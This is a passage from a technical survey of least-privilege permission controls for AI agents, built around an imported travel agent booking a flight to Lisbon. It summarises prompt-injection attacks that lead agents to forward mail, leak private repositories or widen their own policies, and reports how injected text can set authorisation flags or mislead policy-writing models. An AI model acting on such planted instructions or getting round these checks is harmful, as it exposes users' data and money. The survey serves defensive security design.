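The other difficulty is that platforms group operations into overlapping bundles, which OAuth calls scopes, instead of offering a separate permission for each operation. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 API methods are available through more than one route in the hierarchy of scopes that Zhu and colleagues reconstructed. Scope names can also mislead. In Microsoft Outlook, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't cover every method that `Mail.Read` does, although its name suggests it would.

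Because of the overlap, choosing the narrowest permission for each operation can give the wrong answer. Suppose a task needs operations x and y. Permission A covers x and one other operation, B covers y and one other, and C covers x, y and one other. If a permission's weight is the number of operations it covers, this method chooses A for x and B for y, for a total weight of 4. But C alone covers both x and y, with a weight of 3.

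There may also be no single smallest grant. Xu compared permissions by what they let the holder do, without assigning weights, using the tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% on Google, there were at least two minimal grants that could not be ranked, because each allowed something the other didn't. Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is an example:

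| Permission | Methods it authorises | Of these, methods that change something | Services it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A host worried about leaks should probably choose the first, and a host worried about damage the second. Any set of weights favours one of them, so whoever sets the weights makes this choice, perhaps without realising it. Microsoft's four-level privilege rating is often too coarse to help. For one task, it gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and one that reaches 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

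Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the 30% is weak evidence of how often working agents run into this. Still, the mechanism is real, and permissions that allow the same task can differ widely in scope. For example, an agent can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with a permission that allows 6 operations or with one that allows 265.

In Xu's tests on 23,448 artificial workflows, each within a single Google API, a program that took the narrowest sufficient permission at each step, without looking ahead, ended up with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. Hosts that can't predict T may therefore give agents little excess authority if they grant permissions step by step, at least on platforms with scopes as fine as Google's.

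### Whether models choose small grants themselves

Hosts can't leave much of this to agents, because many don't reliably pick the least powerful tool, according to the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier. In that test, ToolPrivBench, 6 of 11 models often chose a more powerful tool than the task needed. Yang and colleagues published the benchmark in 2026 with the paper "When lower privileges suffice". As Xu notes, its human reviewers threw out scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous, so the models failed on the clear cases.

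Xu's own experiment seems to show the opposite. Six frontier models chose from lists of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, after being told to pick the one that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. The most likely explanation is that the models can recognise a small grant when asked for one, but don't look for it while doing other work. This isn't certain, because the two tests also used different models and formats.

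Even in Xu's test, the models chose the narrowest grant only 74.1% of the time, and 18.1% of their choices allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest. In a related test in which every option was minimal, telling the models how many operations each grant allowed raised how often they chose the narrowest from 54.6% to 79.9%. A host that lets a model propose grants should give it those counts.

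### Five places to narrow a grant

Platform permissions are only one of the things a host can restrict. It can narrow a grant at five levels:

| Level | What the host decides | For the Lisbon flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible tools | Which tools the agent learns about | No mail tools appear in its list |
| Permitted calls | Which of those tools it may call now | It can't book until the employee has chosen a fare |
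| Arguments | Which values it may put into a call | At most $800, and only this employee's calendar |
| Returned data | How much of the answer it receives | Free and busy times without the names of meetings |
| Delegation | What it may hand on to other agents | It can't pass its calendar access to anyone |

Many systems stop at the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they limit which tools an agent has but don't authorise individual calls. Under those defaults, the payments agent could use its payment tool to pay any amount to anyone.

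### Solving for the smallest set of permissions

MiniScope first reconstructs a hierarchy of scopes from each service's documentation, placing one scope below another if it authorises a subset of the other's methods. When a user makes a request, the agent submits its plan, and a solver finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers every call. If the user approves any new scopes, MiniScope gives the agent a session token. It then checks each call against the approved scopes and attaches the user's real credential only when the call passes. The agent never holds that credential, so it can't get approval for a harmless plan and then use the credential for something else.

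Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests that a language model had written. The solver and the checks added 1–6% to the running time. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. Commercial models from 2025 found the optimal set 70–83% of the time, and open models did so 20–34% of the time. This comparison favours MiniScope somewhat, since "optimal" means the solver's own answer under its own weights. For tasks that spanned several applications, asking a model also used about 50,000 extra tokens (the units of text a model processes) per request.

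They also ran the solver on connectors, the add-ons that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 methods when it needed only 32, and the excess included methods for changing and deleting mail. A host could run the same check on an imported agent's manifest.

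The tests didn't measure attacks or completed tasks. MiniScope guarantees that the agent can't make a call outside the approved scopes, but it doesn't prevent a different call within the same scope, or the same call with different arguments. If the travel agent has a scope for making bookings, MiniScope would allow either a $700 ticket or a $4,000 one.

### Limiting the arguments of each call

Progent can express the $800 limit. Its policies are lists of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule can allow `book_flight` only if the destination is Lisbon and the price is at most 800. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.

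A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Each proposal goes to a solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions with certainty. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, the solver checks whether:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically adopts a new policy if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Lowering the price limit to $600 would take effect automatically, but adding a third flight site would need approval, even if a web page had led the model to treat the site as essential.

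Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that injects instructions into simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On ASB, another public benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 0%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. The paper doesn't report the added delay, though writing and updating policies takes extra model calls.

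The first policy, with no updates, achieved about 96% of the total reduction in attack success rate on AgentDojo, lowering it to 2.5%. This matters because the model writes that policy before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted.

In a test closer to the company's situation, Shi and colleagues applied one shared policy to a coordinator and six specialist agents, including a travel agent and a banking agent. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

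Under the threat model, the attacker can't change the agent itself, but the malicious supplier of an imported agent can. The checks would still apply because they run outside the agent, but the benchmarks don't test this case. The researchers also removed two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, which steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They consider these attacks outside the scope of privilege control, and they are right that no permission rule would catch them. But a travel supplier that earns commission has a motive to do the same thing.

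*PAuth* goes further than rules about tools. It criticises OAuth for authorising an operator, such as "transfer", when the user's task implies a specific operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". In PAuth, submitting a task in ordinary language authorises only the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. The system derives from the task a symbolic description of the calls each service should expect. Each value in a call also carries a record of its origin, which the service can check.

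For the Lisbon flight, the payment service could then check both that the price was under $800 and that it came from the chosen fare. This would catch an agent that picks a $300 fare and submits a payment of $790, which a simple limit would allow. But the services have to do the checking, so the company couldn't adopt PAuth without their support. Its own payments agent might support it long before any airline does.

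### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

A host can also change which tools the agent sees as the work proceeds. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) filters the tools at each step. It distinguishes excessive agency, in which an agent has tools it doesn't need, from insufficient agency, in which it fails to use tools it does need. A filter judged only on excessive agency can get a perfect score by hiding every tool.

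Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give a full algorithm for this, called risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its cost and its risk level. Riskier tools also have authorisation variables, which are facts such as `payment_confirmed` that must be true before the agent may see the tool. The system keeps a record of the facts established so far and repeats these steps before each action:

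1. If the record contains every fact in the goal, show no tools.
2. Otherwise, find the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current facts to the goal.
3. Take the tools in that sequence that could run now.
4. Keep the low-risk ones. Keep a riskier one only if all its authorisation variables are in the record.
5. If nothing is left, show the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish a missing authorisation variable, such as one that asks the user to confirm.
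6. If no such tool exists, show nothing risky and ask for outside help.

The score of a sequence is:

score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

Low-risk tools have a risk of 0, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The host chooses λ, the weight on risk, which determines how many extra steps the system will take to avoid riskier tools. If each step adds 1 to the score, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ and six low-risk steps score 6, so the system chooses the longer route whenever λ is above 1.25.

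The designers built their own benchmark, RiskGate, with 100 tools and 182 tasks. They first replaced the model with a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. A version that selected tools by usefulness but ignored risk let 25% of attacks through, and the full method with λ = 2 let none through. The program completed every task in all three setups. Seven hosted language models showed the same fall from 25% to zero on the 80 tasks designed to tempt the agent into misusing a risky tool. On average, the models used about 17% more tokens with the full method than with the version that ignored risk.

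The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because an agent can't call a tool that the platform has withheld. As long as the gate works, the design guarantees a result of zero. The 25% is the share of those tasks, 20 of 80, that the designers gave a risky shortcut. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge this and say the most important gap is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

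In the tests, attack success rose back to 25% when injected text could set the authorisation variables itself. The method therefore depends on which tools the host trusts to set those variables, and the benchmark's contracts are rather permissive about this. They let the tool that reads an email establish `deletion_approved` for the tool that deletes one. The company would want `payment_confirmed` to come from the employee, not from anything the travel agent reports.

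The three methods with published figures compare as follows:

| | MiniScope | Progent | Risk-aware causal gating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main level | Permitted calls, grouped by scope | Calls and arguments | Visible tools |
| Test set | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | AgentDojo and ASB | RiskGate, the designers' own |
| Attack success | Not tested | 39.9% to 1.0%; 70.3% to 3.9% | 25% to 0%, compared with ignoring risk |
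| Legitimate tasks | Not tested | About as many as without it | All completed at λ = 2 |
| Overhead | 1–6% more time | No figure | About 17% more tokens |

The tests have too little in common for these figures to show which method is best. The methods also work well together. A host could hide the mail tools, limit the scopes behind the remaining tools and check the price in each booking. For the travel agent, the argument checks matter most, because the amount and the payee determine how much money the company can lose.

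### When the policy itself is wrong

Whatever misleads the agent might also mislead a language model that writes its policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, warning that malicious text in a tool's output could cause an update to loosen the limits. It adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver's check protects against malicious text only if someone competent reviews the expansions. If the host approves them automatically, a misled model can still widen the grant. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on this weakness, including injected text that told the model to permit all tools, and attack success rose only slightly. This result is reassuring, but it depends on the policy model resisting the injected text, and the solver was supposed to make that resistance unnecessary.

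A safer approach is to set the grant before any untrusted text arrives. In *Authority Is Not a String*, a 2026 design for coding agents, a model predicts what the task will need before it receives the repository's contents or any tool output. The host validates this prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task, and sub-agents can only receive authority within that limit. A fixed limit makes an agent less flexible. The agent couldn't carry out Alice's to-do list, for example, because nobody would have known about Slack when the host set the limit.

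The host also has to separate writing a policy from enforcing it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. In some, a model writes the policy and ordinary code applies it, so a mistake in the policy is at least constant and visible. In others, a model writes the enforcement code or judges each action, and an injected instruction may change the outcome. None of the 21 fully combines low effort for users, formally grounded policies and deterministic enforcement.

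The supplier of an imported agent may also be able to influence Progent's policy model, because the model reads the definitions of the available tools and the supplier may have written some of them. If a tool's description claims that every flight search requires access to the mailbox, the model could accept that claim before the task begins. The company should therefore write its own short descriptions for the policy model, or at least limit the model to tools that passed the manifest review. Zhu and colleagues also point out that users paste text from elsewhere into their requests, so an employee's request that includes a forwarded hotel offer may contain instructions from whoever wrote the offer.

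Narrow grants can also block legitimate work. With λ at 0.5 instead of 2, risk-aware causal gating failed half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. On AgentDojo, a simpler defence that removed whole tools before the task began completed fewer legitimate tasks than Progent and let more attacks through. Removing a tool blocks its legitimate calls along with the harmful ones, and keeping it allows both, so limiting the arguments a tool accepts can improve security and task completion.

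Hosts can make refusals less disruptive by explaining them to the agent and by adding permissions in small steps. Both work better if the first grant is a reasonable guess at what the task needs, because fewer extensions then need a person's approval.

### The grant for Lisbon

To reduce the manifest's six permissions to the smallest sufficient set, the company starts from the operations: finding out when the employee can travel, comparing fares and booking one. None of these needs the mail, payment or file permissions that the company provisionally struck out. The travel agent only has to make a booking for the payments agent to pay, which gives three permissions:

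| Permission | Limits |
| --- | --- |
| Read the calendar | This employee's free and busy times on the possible travel dates |
| Search for flights | Two named sites, to which it may send only the route, the dates and the number of passengers |
| Make a booking | One flight to Lisbon, at most $800 including fees, after the employee has chosen the fare |

Google has a permission that covers only free and busy times, but another calendar service might only offer access to the whole calendar. In that case, the company can keep the broad credential itself and give the travel agent a small tool that looks up the relevant dates and returns only the free and busy times. This works for most bundled permissions, but the company has to write and maintain the tool.

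With weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, the manifest's six permissions total 12 and these three total 5. These totals leave out most of the reduction in risk, because the weights are the same for an $800 booking and a $5,000 one. The limit of one booking also protects against honest mistakes. If the first attempt times out and the agent tries again, the second attempt fails, and someone can check whether the first went through.

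The plan may still change. If neither site has a fare under $800, the travel agent might ask to expand its grant so it can search a third site or spend $900. The company can add a reputable flight site with little review, since the agent would send it only a route and some dates. But the extra $100 is up to the employee, or to whoever set the employee's budget.

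## Setting a limit on risk that no grant may exceed

The three permissions for the Lisbon trip are about as few as the task allows, yet they let one agent read an employee's calendar, read web pages written by strangers and send data to outside sites. A minimal grant leaves out only what the task doesn't need, so it is still dangerous if the task needs a dangerous set of permissions.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that manages software vulnerabilities. An employee asks it to look up a newly reported flaw online and check whether the company's AI training pipeline uses the affected library. The agent may have good reason to access both the web and the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A solver that removes only excess permissions would leave both in place, even though together they let the agent send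 the weights to anyone.

Spending can cause the same problem even when no secret data is involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for its renewal. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked it to sign. OpenAI suggests looking at an agent's maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For the travel agent, this might be buying an unwanted $800 ticket or revealing the employee's movements to a stranger.

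A host can guard against such grants by setting a risk ceiling that applies no matter how well the task justifies the request. The ceiling can be a maximum risk level for each tool, a forbidden combination of properties, or a cumulative budget.

### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

The baseline is the set of permissions an agent holds when no task requires more. For an imported travel agent, it can be empty. The envelope is the largest set of permissions the agent may receive without a policy change. The company might include calendar reading, flight search and booking in the travel agent's envelope, but not mail or payments. In the model from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the agent's owner sets the baseline and the envelope, while the organisation's security team sets the ceiling.

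An envelope that is a plain list of permissions can't express rules such as "any two of these but not all three" or "no more than $2,000 a day", so the company needs a ceiling for them.

| Limit | What it determines | For the travel agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | What the agent holds between tasks | Nothing |
| Envelope | What the host may add without a change of policy | Calendar reading, flight search and booking |
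| Maximum risk level | How dangerous a single operation may be | No changes to a payee's bank details |
| Forbidden combination | Which properties may not occur together | No private data in a session that also reads the web and contacts outsiders |
| Cumulative budget | How much risk may add up over time | A limit on total losses from bookings in a day |

Suppliers use these words differently. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends permission boundaries as a "maximum permission ceiling" that holds even if someone edits the agent's own policy. The boundary limits what an agent's role may allow, so it is closer to an envelope. AWS also recommends organisation-wide rules against actions that no agent should take, which work more like a ceiling.

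### A maximum risk level for each tool

Platforms already rank their operations. GitHub's repository roles run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, and AWS classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Both rankings mainly reflect how much an operation can change, so they give little guidance on the risk of overspending or leaking secrets.

Iyer and Suresh Babu, who designed the risk-aware causal gating described earlier, set a tool's risk level by whether its effect is reversible, whether outsiders can see it and whether it transfers anything of value. Searching and reading are low-risk, moving a file or updating a calendar event is medium-risk, and sending mail, deleting data or transferring money is high-risk. Two people labelled the tools separately and disagreed about some of them. For example, moving a calendar event is usually harmless,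 but the event might be a legal deadline. When they disagreed, the higher label applied, because a label that is too high only adds an authorisation step, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for at a cost, and those that can't be compensated for at all. In the Lisbon task, a fare search changes nothing. The travel agent can release a seat it has put on hold, and it can cancel a refundable ticket for a fee. But nobody can take back a passport number that a stranger has read. A better model or prompt might keep the agent from disclosing the number, but it can't make the disclosure easier to undo.

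The same tool can also be more dangerous in some calls than in others. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system with 85 tools that adjusts the risk level at each call. It numbers the levels from 0 (low) to 3 (critical) and calculates:

final level = base level + adjustments, kept between 0 and 3

| Circumstance | Adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10 records affected | +1 |
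| A batch of more than 5 items | +1 |
| Records of a different brand in the same organisation | +1 |
| Published content overwritten | +1 |
| No way to undo the action | +1 |
| Exactly one record affected | −1 |
| Only the caller's own store affected | −1 |

In Pan and Hou's example, creating one maintenance ticket is low-risk and creating a batch of 50 is medium-risk. According to the table, the batch adds two levels, one for the number of records and one for being a batch. The batch is medium-risk only if all the tickets are for the caller's own store, which takes one level off. Otherwise it is high-risk, and the system waits for a person to approve it.

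Over four weeks, the system handled 1,247 calls that changed something, and Pan and Hou count 23 unnecessary escalations, or 1.84% of the calls. But if the average escalation rate of 18.3% applies to all 1,247 calls, the system escalated about 228 of them, and about one in ten of those escalations was unnecessary. The published figures don't cover risky calls that the rules missed.

The adjustments would also work badly for the travel agent. Buying a non-refundable ticket goes up a level because it can't be undone and down a level because it affects one record, so it stays at the base level whatever the price. A company that adopts this method for purchases should add the amount as a factor.

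A ceiling on risk blocks a request even if someone approves it during the task. Requiring approval at a certain risk level is weaker, because someone can still approve the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Pan and Hou's system has one true ceiling, a rule that blocks every operation that crosses from one customer organisation's data to another's, whatever the calculated risk. The company could likewise let the employee approve a booking but never let an imported agent change a payee's bank details.

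Risk levels also miss dangerous sequences of actions, as Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge. Reading a calendar and searching for fares are each low-risk, but an agent that does both can put the calendar's contents into its search.

### Forbidden combinations and the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this problem. It builds on the combination that made mail reading and browsing risky together in the travel agent's manifest, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of the following properties within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

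- **U**: it processes untrusted input
- **S**: it has access to sensitive data or systems
- **X**: it can change state or communicate externally

Meta's example is a mail assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can stop the attack by removing or restricting any one of the three properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes U. It could run in a test environment with no real mail, which removes S. Or the developer could restrict X by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

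Meta also describes a travel assistant much like the one in the Lisbon example. It searches the web and has access to the user's private details, so it has U and S, and Meta restricts X. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. Otherwise, it could put private data in an address, and the site's owner would receive the data as soon as the assistant tried to open the page.

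A new session starts with a fresh context, which contains nothing the agent read earlier. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. Its rule therefore limits only what an agent may do alone, though a host can forbid the combination even with supervision.

The filter in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* has no exceptions. After other components have worked out a grant, ordinary code checks it for forbidden combinations. In the example policy, an agent that can read the database can't also send external mail or make web requests, and the filter always removes the external permission. This is stricter than the Rule of Two because it applies whether or not the agent has read anything untrusted. In the Lisbon example, a rule like this would leave the company with an agent that can read the calendar but can't look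 for a flight. Removing calendar access instead would be more useful.

A session that satisfies the Rule of Two can still go wrong. A fare page could mislead an agent with only U and X into booking the wrong flight, and the agent could also make that mistake on its own. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges and should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

### Budgets from 2004 to 2026

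Risk levels and forbidden combinations do not limit how many times an agent can repeat an allowed action. If the company allows one $800 booking at a time, an agent can make 20 such bookings and spend $16,000. A cumulative budget limits the agent's total spending.

The idea came from controls on people's access to classified documents. In 2004, the JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed how these documents were handled. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the panel found the rules so unwieldy that military staff often bypassed them. The panel wanted to judge the risk of each transaction, rather than rely on a label based on how much damage a document's disclosure could do. For example, showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy.

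JASON proposed measuring this risk in tokens. One token would stand for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on screen for one day, and riskier access would cost more tokens. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, objected that JASON had given no uniform way to calculate a token's value. They defined risk as expected damage:

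risk = probability of damage × value of damage

In their scheme, an organisation sets a soft and a hard boundary on risk. It allows any access below the soft boundary and denies any above the hard one. Between them, it can allow the access with extra precautions and charge the user for the risk above the soft boundary. If the boundaries are 10 and 50 units, an access with a risk of 30 uses 20 units of the user's credit. Cheng and colleagues compare this to a credit card, and also suggest an internal market where employees could trade units of risk. They admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that this is true of every access policy.

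*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) criticised this scheme for giving the most tokens to people with the highest clearance, who could do the most damage, and for charging nothing for misuse of ordinary permissions. In the paper's own model, users pay a base price for permissions that their role includes and a higher price for all others, so an unexpected need doesn't automatically lead to a refusal.

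Salim and colleagues had hospitals in mind, where refusing access can harm a patient. They cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which 17% of accesses to patient records went through an emergency exception, and 74% of staff had permission to use it. With so many exceptions, nobody could realistically check for misuse. Under a budget, a clerk whose role covers every patient's record could open only as many as the budget allows, and so could not copy the whole database.

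These schemes depended partly on people wanting to save their budget, either for a reward or to avoid an audit. An agent has no such motive unless someone builds it in, so a host has to enforce the budget.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, apply budgets to agents' effects on the outside world. A researcher had already used the name in a proposal for governing military AI agents, but for a simpler cap that adds up charges and needs a person to renew it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge each action for its residual loss, meaning what the company would still lose after any refund or repair. A $700 ticket with a $100 cancellation fee would cost about $100 of the budget, and the same ticket without a refund would cost $700. Since nobody knows the loss in advance, the charge is a high estimate, such as the 95th percentile. The system refuses an action if:

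charges already reserved or committed + new charge > budget

In one simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert then led every agent to try to buy at once. The company lost 25% of an order's value on average and 52% at the 95th percentile. The budget counted each order at the 95th-percentile loss, so a typical $15,000 order used $7,800 of it, although the average loss on that order was only $3,750.

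With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. With the budget, the agents stayed within the tolerance in every run, and actual losses were about 48% of it because the charges were higher than the average loss. An emergency stop was less effective because it reacted only after losses had occurred. When the stop was delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance.

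The main result follows almost directly from the set-up, since a check on one order can't take account of the total. The tests with incorrect charges are more informative. When charges were half what they should have been, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, this rose to 77%. Charges four times too high were safe, but the agents completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value.

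Losses may also cluster because agents react to the same events. When the price alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs even though the recorded charges stayed within the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed recorded runs from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, to see whether real agents behave alike. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, on average 84% produced the same outside effect.

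The schemes differ most in what they charge for.

| Scheme | What uses up the budget | What happens when it runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JASON tokens, 2004 | Each access, according to its risk | The employee asks a manager for more |
| Fuzzy multi-level security, 2007 | Risk above the soft boundary | The employee buys more risk units, if there is a market |
| Budget-aware roles, 2013 | Every use of a permission | The system flags the user for audit |
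| Irreversibility budget, 2026 | Each effect, according to its residual loss | The system refuses, or records an approved exception |
| Elastic least privilege, 2026 | Extra authority, for every minute the agent holds it | The system withdraws the extra authority; the owner can approve more |

### How elastic least privilege sets its prices

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed this last scheme in October 2026, in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. They combine the Rule of Two with a budget. A component outside the model, called the issuer, hands out credentials and assumes that the agent may be hostile. When the agent requests a permission, the issuer follows these steps:

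1. It refuses anything outside the envelope.
2. It refuses any permission that would complete a forbidden combination.
3. It works out the new cost per minute. If the budget couldn't cover that cost for a set time, it refers the request to the owner.
4. Otherwise, it grants the permission as a lease, which ends automatically.

The properties U, S and X are sticky, meaning they stay with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced them. An agent that has read a private file still has the text in its context after losing access to the file. The session ends only when the host discards that context, and the agent can't start a new session to get around the rule. Sub-agents inherit the session's properties.

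Meta is more lenient in one case. It would let an agent browse the web and then open private data if the agent permanently loses its outside connection in between. Sticky properties rule this out because X, like U and S, stays with the session. The reason for stickiness is clear for U and S, since text remains in the context. It is weaker for X, because an agent without a connection can't send out what it reads later unless it arranged a way beforehand, such as a rule that forwards new mail.

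The cost of a permission depends first on its weight, on the scale of 1, 3 and 9 introduced earlier for reading, writing and administering. The issuer then multiplies by a factor called stiffness, which rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the stiffness is:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. With all three, s would be infinite, but the issuer has already refused the request by then. If there are several forbidden combinations, the closest one counts. The total cost per minute is:

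cost rate = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum covers every permission the agent holds above its baseline. The permission's weight is w, and h is a penalty for repeated requests, which starts at 1 and rises if the agent has recently asked for other permissions. Since s applies to the whole sum, a permission that adds a new property also increases how much the existing permissions add to the total. The agent gains nothing by acquiring a dangerous set of permissions in small steps, because the total depends on what it holds.

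The cost comes out of a budget that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. This limits how much extra authority the agent can hold over any period:

Σ (weight × minutes held) ≤ starting budget + refill rate × minutes + approved additions

The bound holds because s and h are always at least 1, so a permission of weight w always uses at least w units a minute. With a starting budget of 600 and a refill of 5 a minute, the limit for one hour is 900, equivalent to holding five write permissions for the whole hour. The stiffness factor and the surcharge usually make the real limit lower. The guarantee doesn't depend on them or on the agent's cooperation, but it does assume that the issuer can withdraw permissions immediately.

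The issuer also shows the agent these prices, including those of its unused permissions, and lets it give permissions back early. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa hope that agents will then choose plans that need less authority, but they haven't tested this.

### Two simulated cases

The cases illustrate the model with a coding agent whose user has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, so every session starts with U. The budget is 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The cases come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to make the model's behaviour visible, so they show how the rules work but are not experimental evidence that the rules work well.

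In one case, the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code adds 1.5 units of risk a minute, and reading and writing together add 12, because writing to a public repository adds X. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, requests write access for six more and then gives up both permissions. The total is 93 units, including a small amount added for the second request. If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240.

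The other case simulates the GitHub attack described earlier, in which a planted instruction leads an agent to publish its user's private code. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute. Each request adds to the surcharge, and the total charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After the eighth repository, the agent's remaining budget is too small for another, so the issuer combines its further requests into a single question to the owner. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

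The agent tries to publish the code twice, once while it has access to the private repositories and once afterwards. The ceiling blocks both attempts, because the session has U and S and publishing would add X. The budget alone would not have prevented the leak, because it only limits the agent to eight private repositories, for between 11 and 18 minutes each, which is plenty of time to copy them if the agent can send anything out.

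### The ceiling applied to Lisbon

The same ceiling rules out the travel agent's three-permission grant. The calendar adds S, the flight sites add U and the booking adds X. Delaying the booking wouldn't help, because a search also sends data to an outside site and so counts as X.

If the travel agent runs on its supplier's servers, any data it reads has already left the company, and no later check can prevent that. This is another reason not to give the agent access to the calendar.

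The company can have the orchestrator read the calendar and pass on only two dates, one for each flight. Under the elastic model, a sub-agent inherits S from the orchestrator's session, so the company also needs a trusted component that accepts only two dates and starts a separate session for the travel agent. Two dates within the next year can carry only about 17 bits, roughly two characters of text, so they can leak very little of the calendar's other contents.

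The travel agent's answer needs similar treatment. The orchestrator has seen the calendar and can instruct the payments agent, so reading free text from a flight site would give it all three properties. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team of agents that avoids this problem by limiting what any model can read of an outside sender's message to a few extracted fields. For the Lisbon trip, the fields could be the airline, flight number, times and price.

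With the calendar out of the way, the travel agent's session has only U and X, so the stiffness is 3. With an empty baseline and no surcharge, the costs are:

| Permissions | Properties | Calculation | Cost per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | U, X | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Search and booking | U, X | 3 × (1 + 3) | 12 |
| Calendar, search and booking | U, S, X | None | Refused |

With 12 units spent and 5 refilled each minute, the budget falls by 7 a minute, so 600 units would last about 86 minutes. This assumes that the agent keeps renewing its booking permission, since a permission with a weight of 3 lasts at most 20 minutes in the model. The surcharge on each renewal would shorten this time.

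The agent can do much better by searching first. Searching uses 3 units a minute, less than the refill, so the agent can look for fares until its search permission expires without using up the budget. If it requests the booking permission only after the employee has chosen a fare, and finishes within ten minutes, the budget falls by about 70.

### Where the limits can fail

The 86-minute figure depends heavily on the weights, which are arbitrary. If the company gave booking a weight of 9 instead of 3, the two permissions would use 30 units a minute and the budget would last 24 minutes. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that the ceiling and the exposure bound hold for any positive weights. The weights determine how often the agent has to stop and ask, and how much access a given budget allows. A company can start with rough values and adjust them using records of ordinary tasks.

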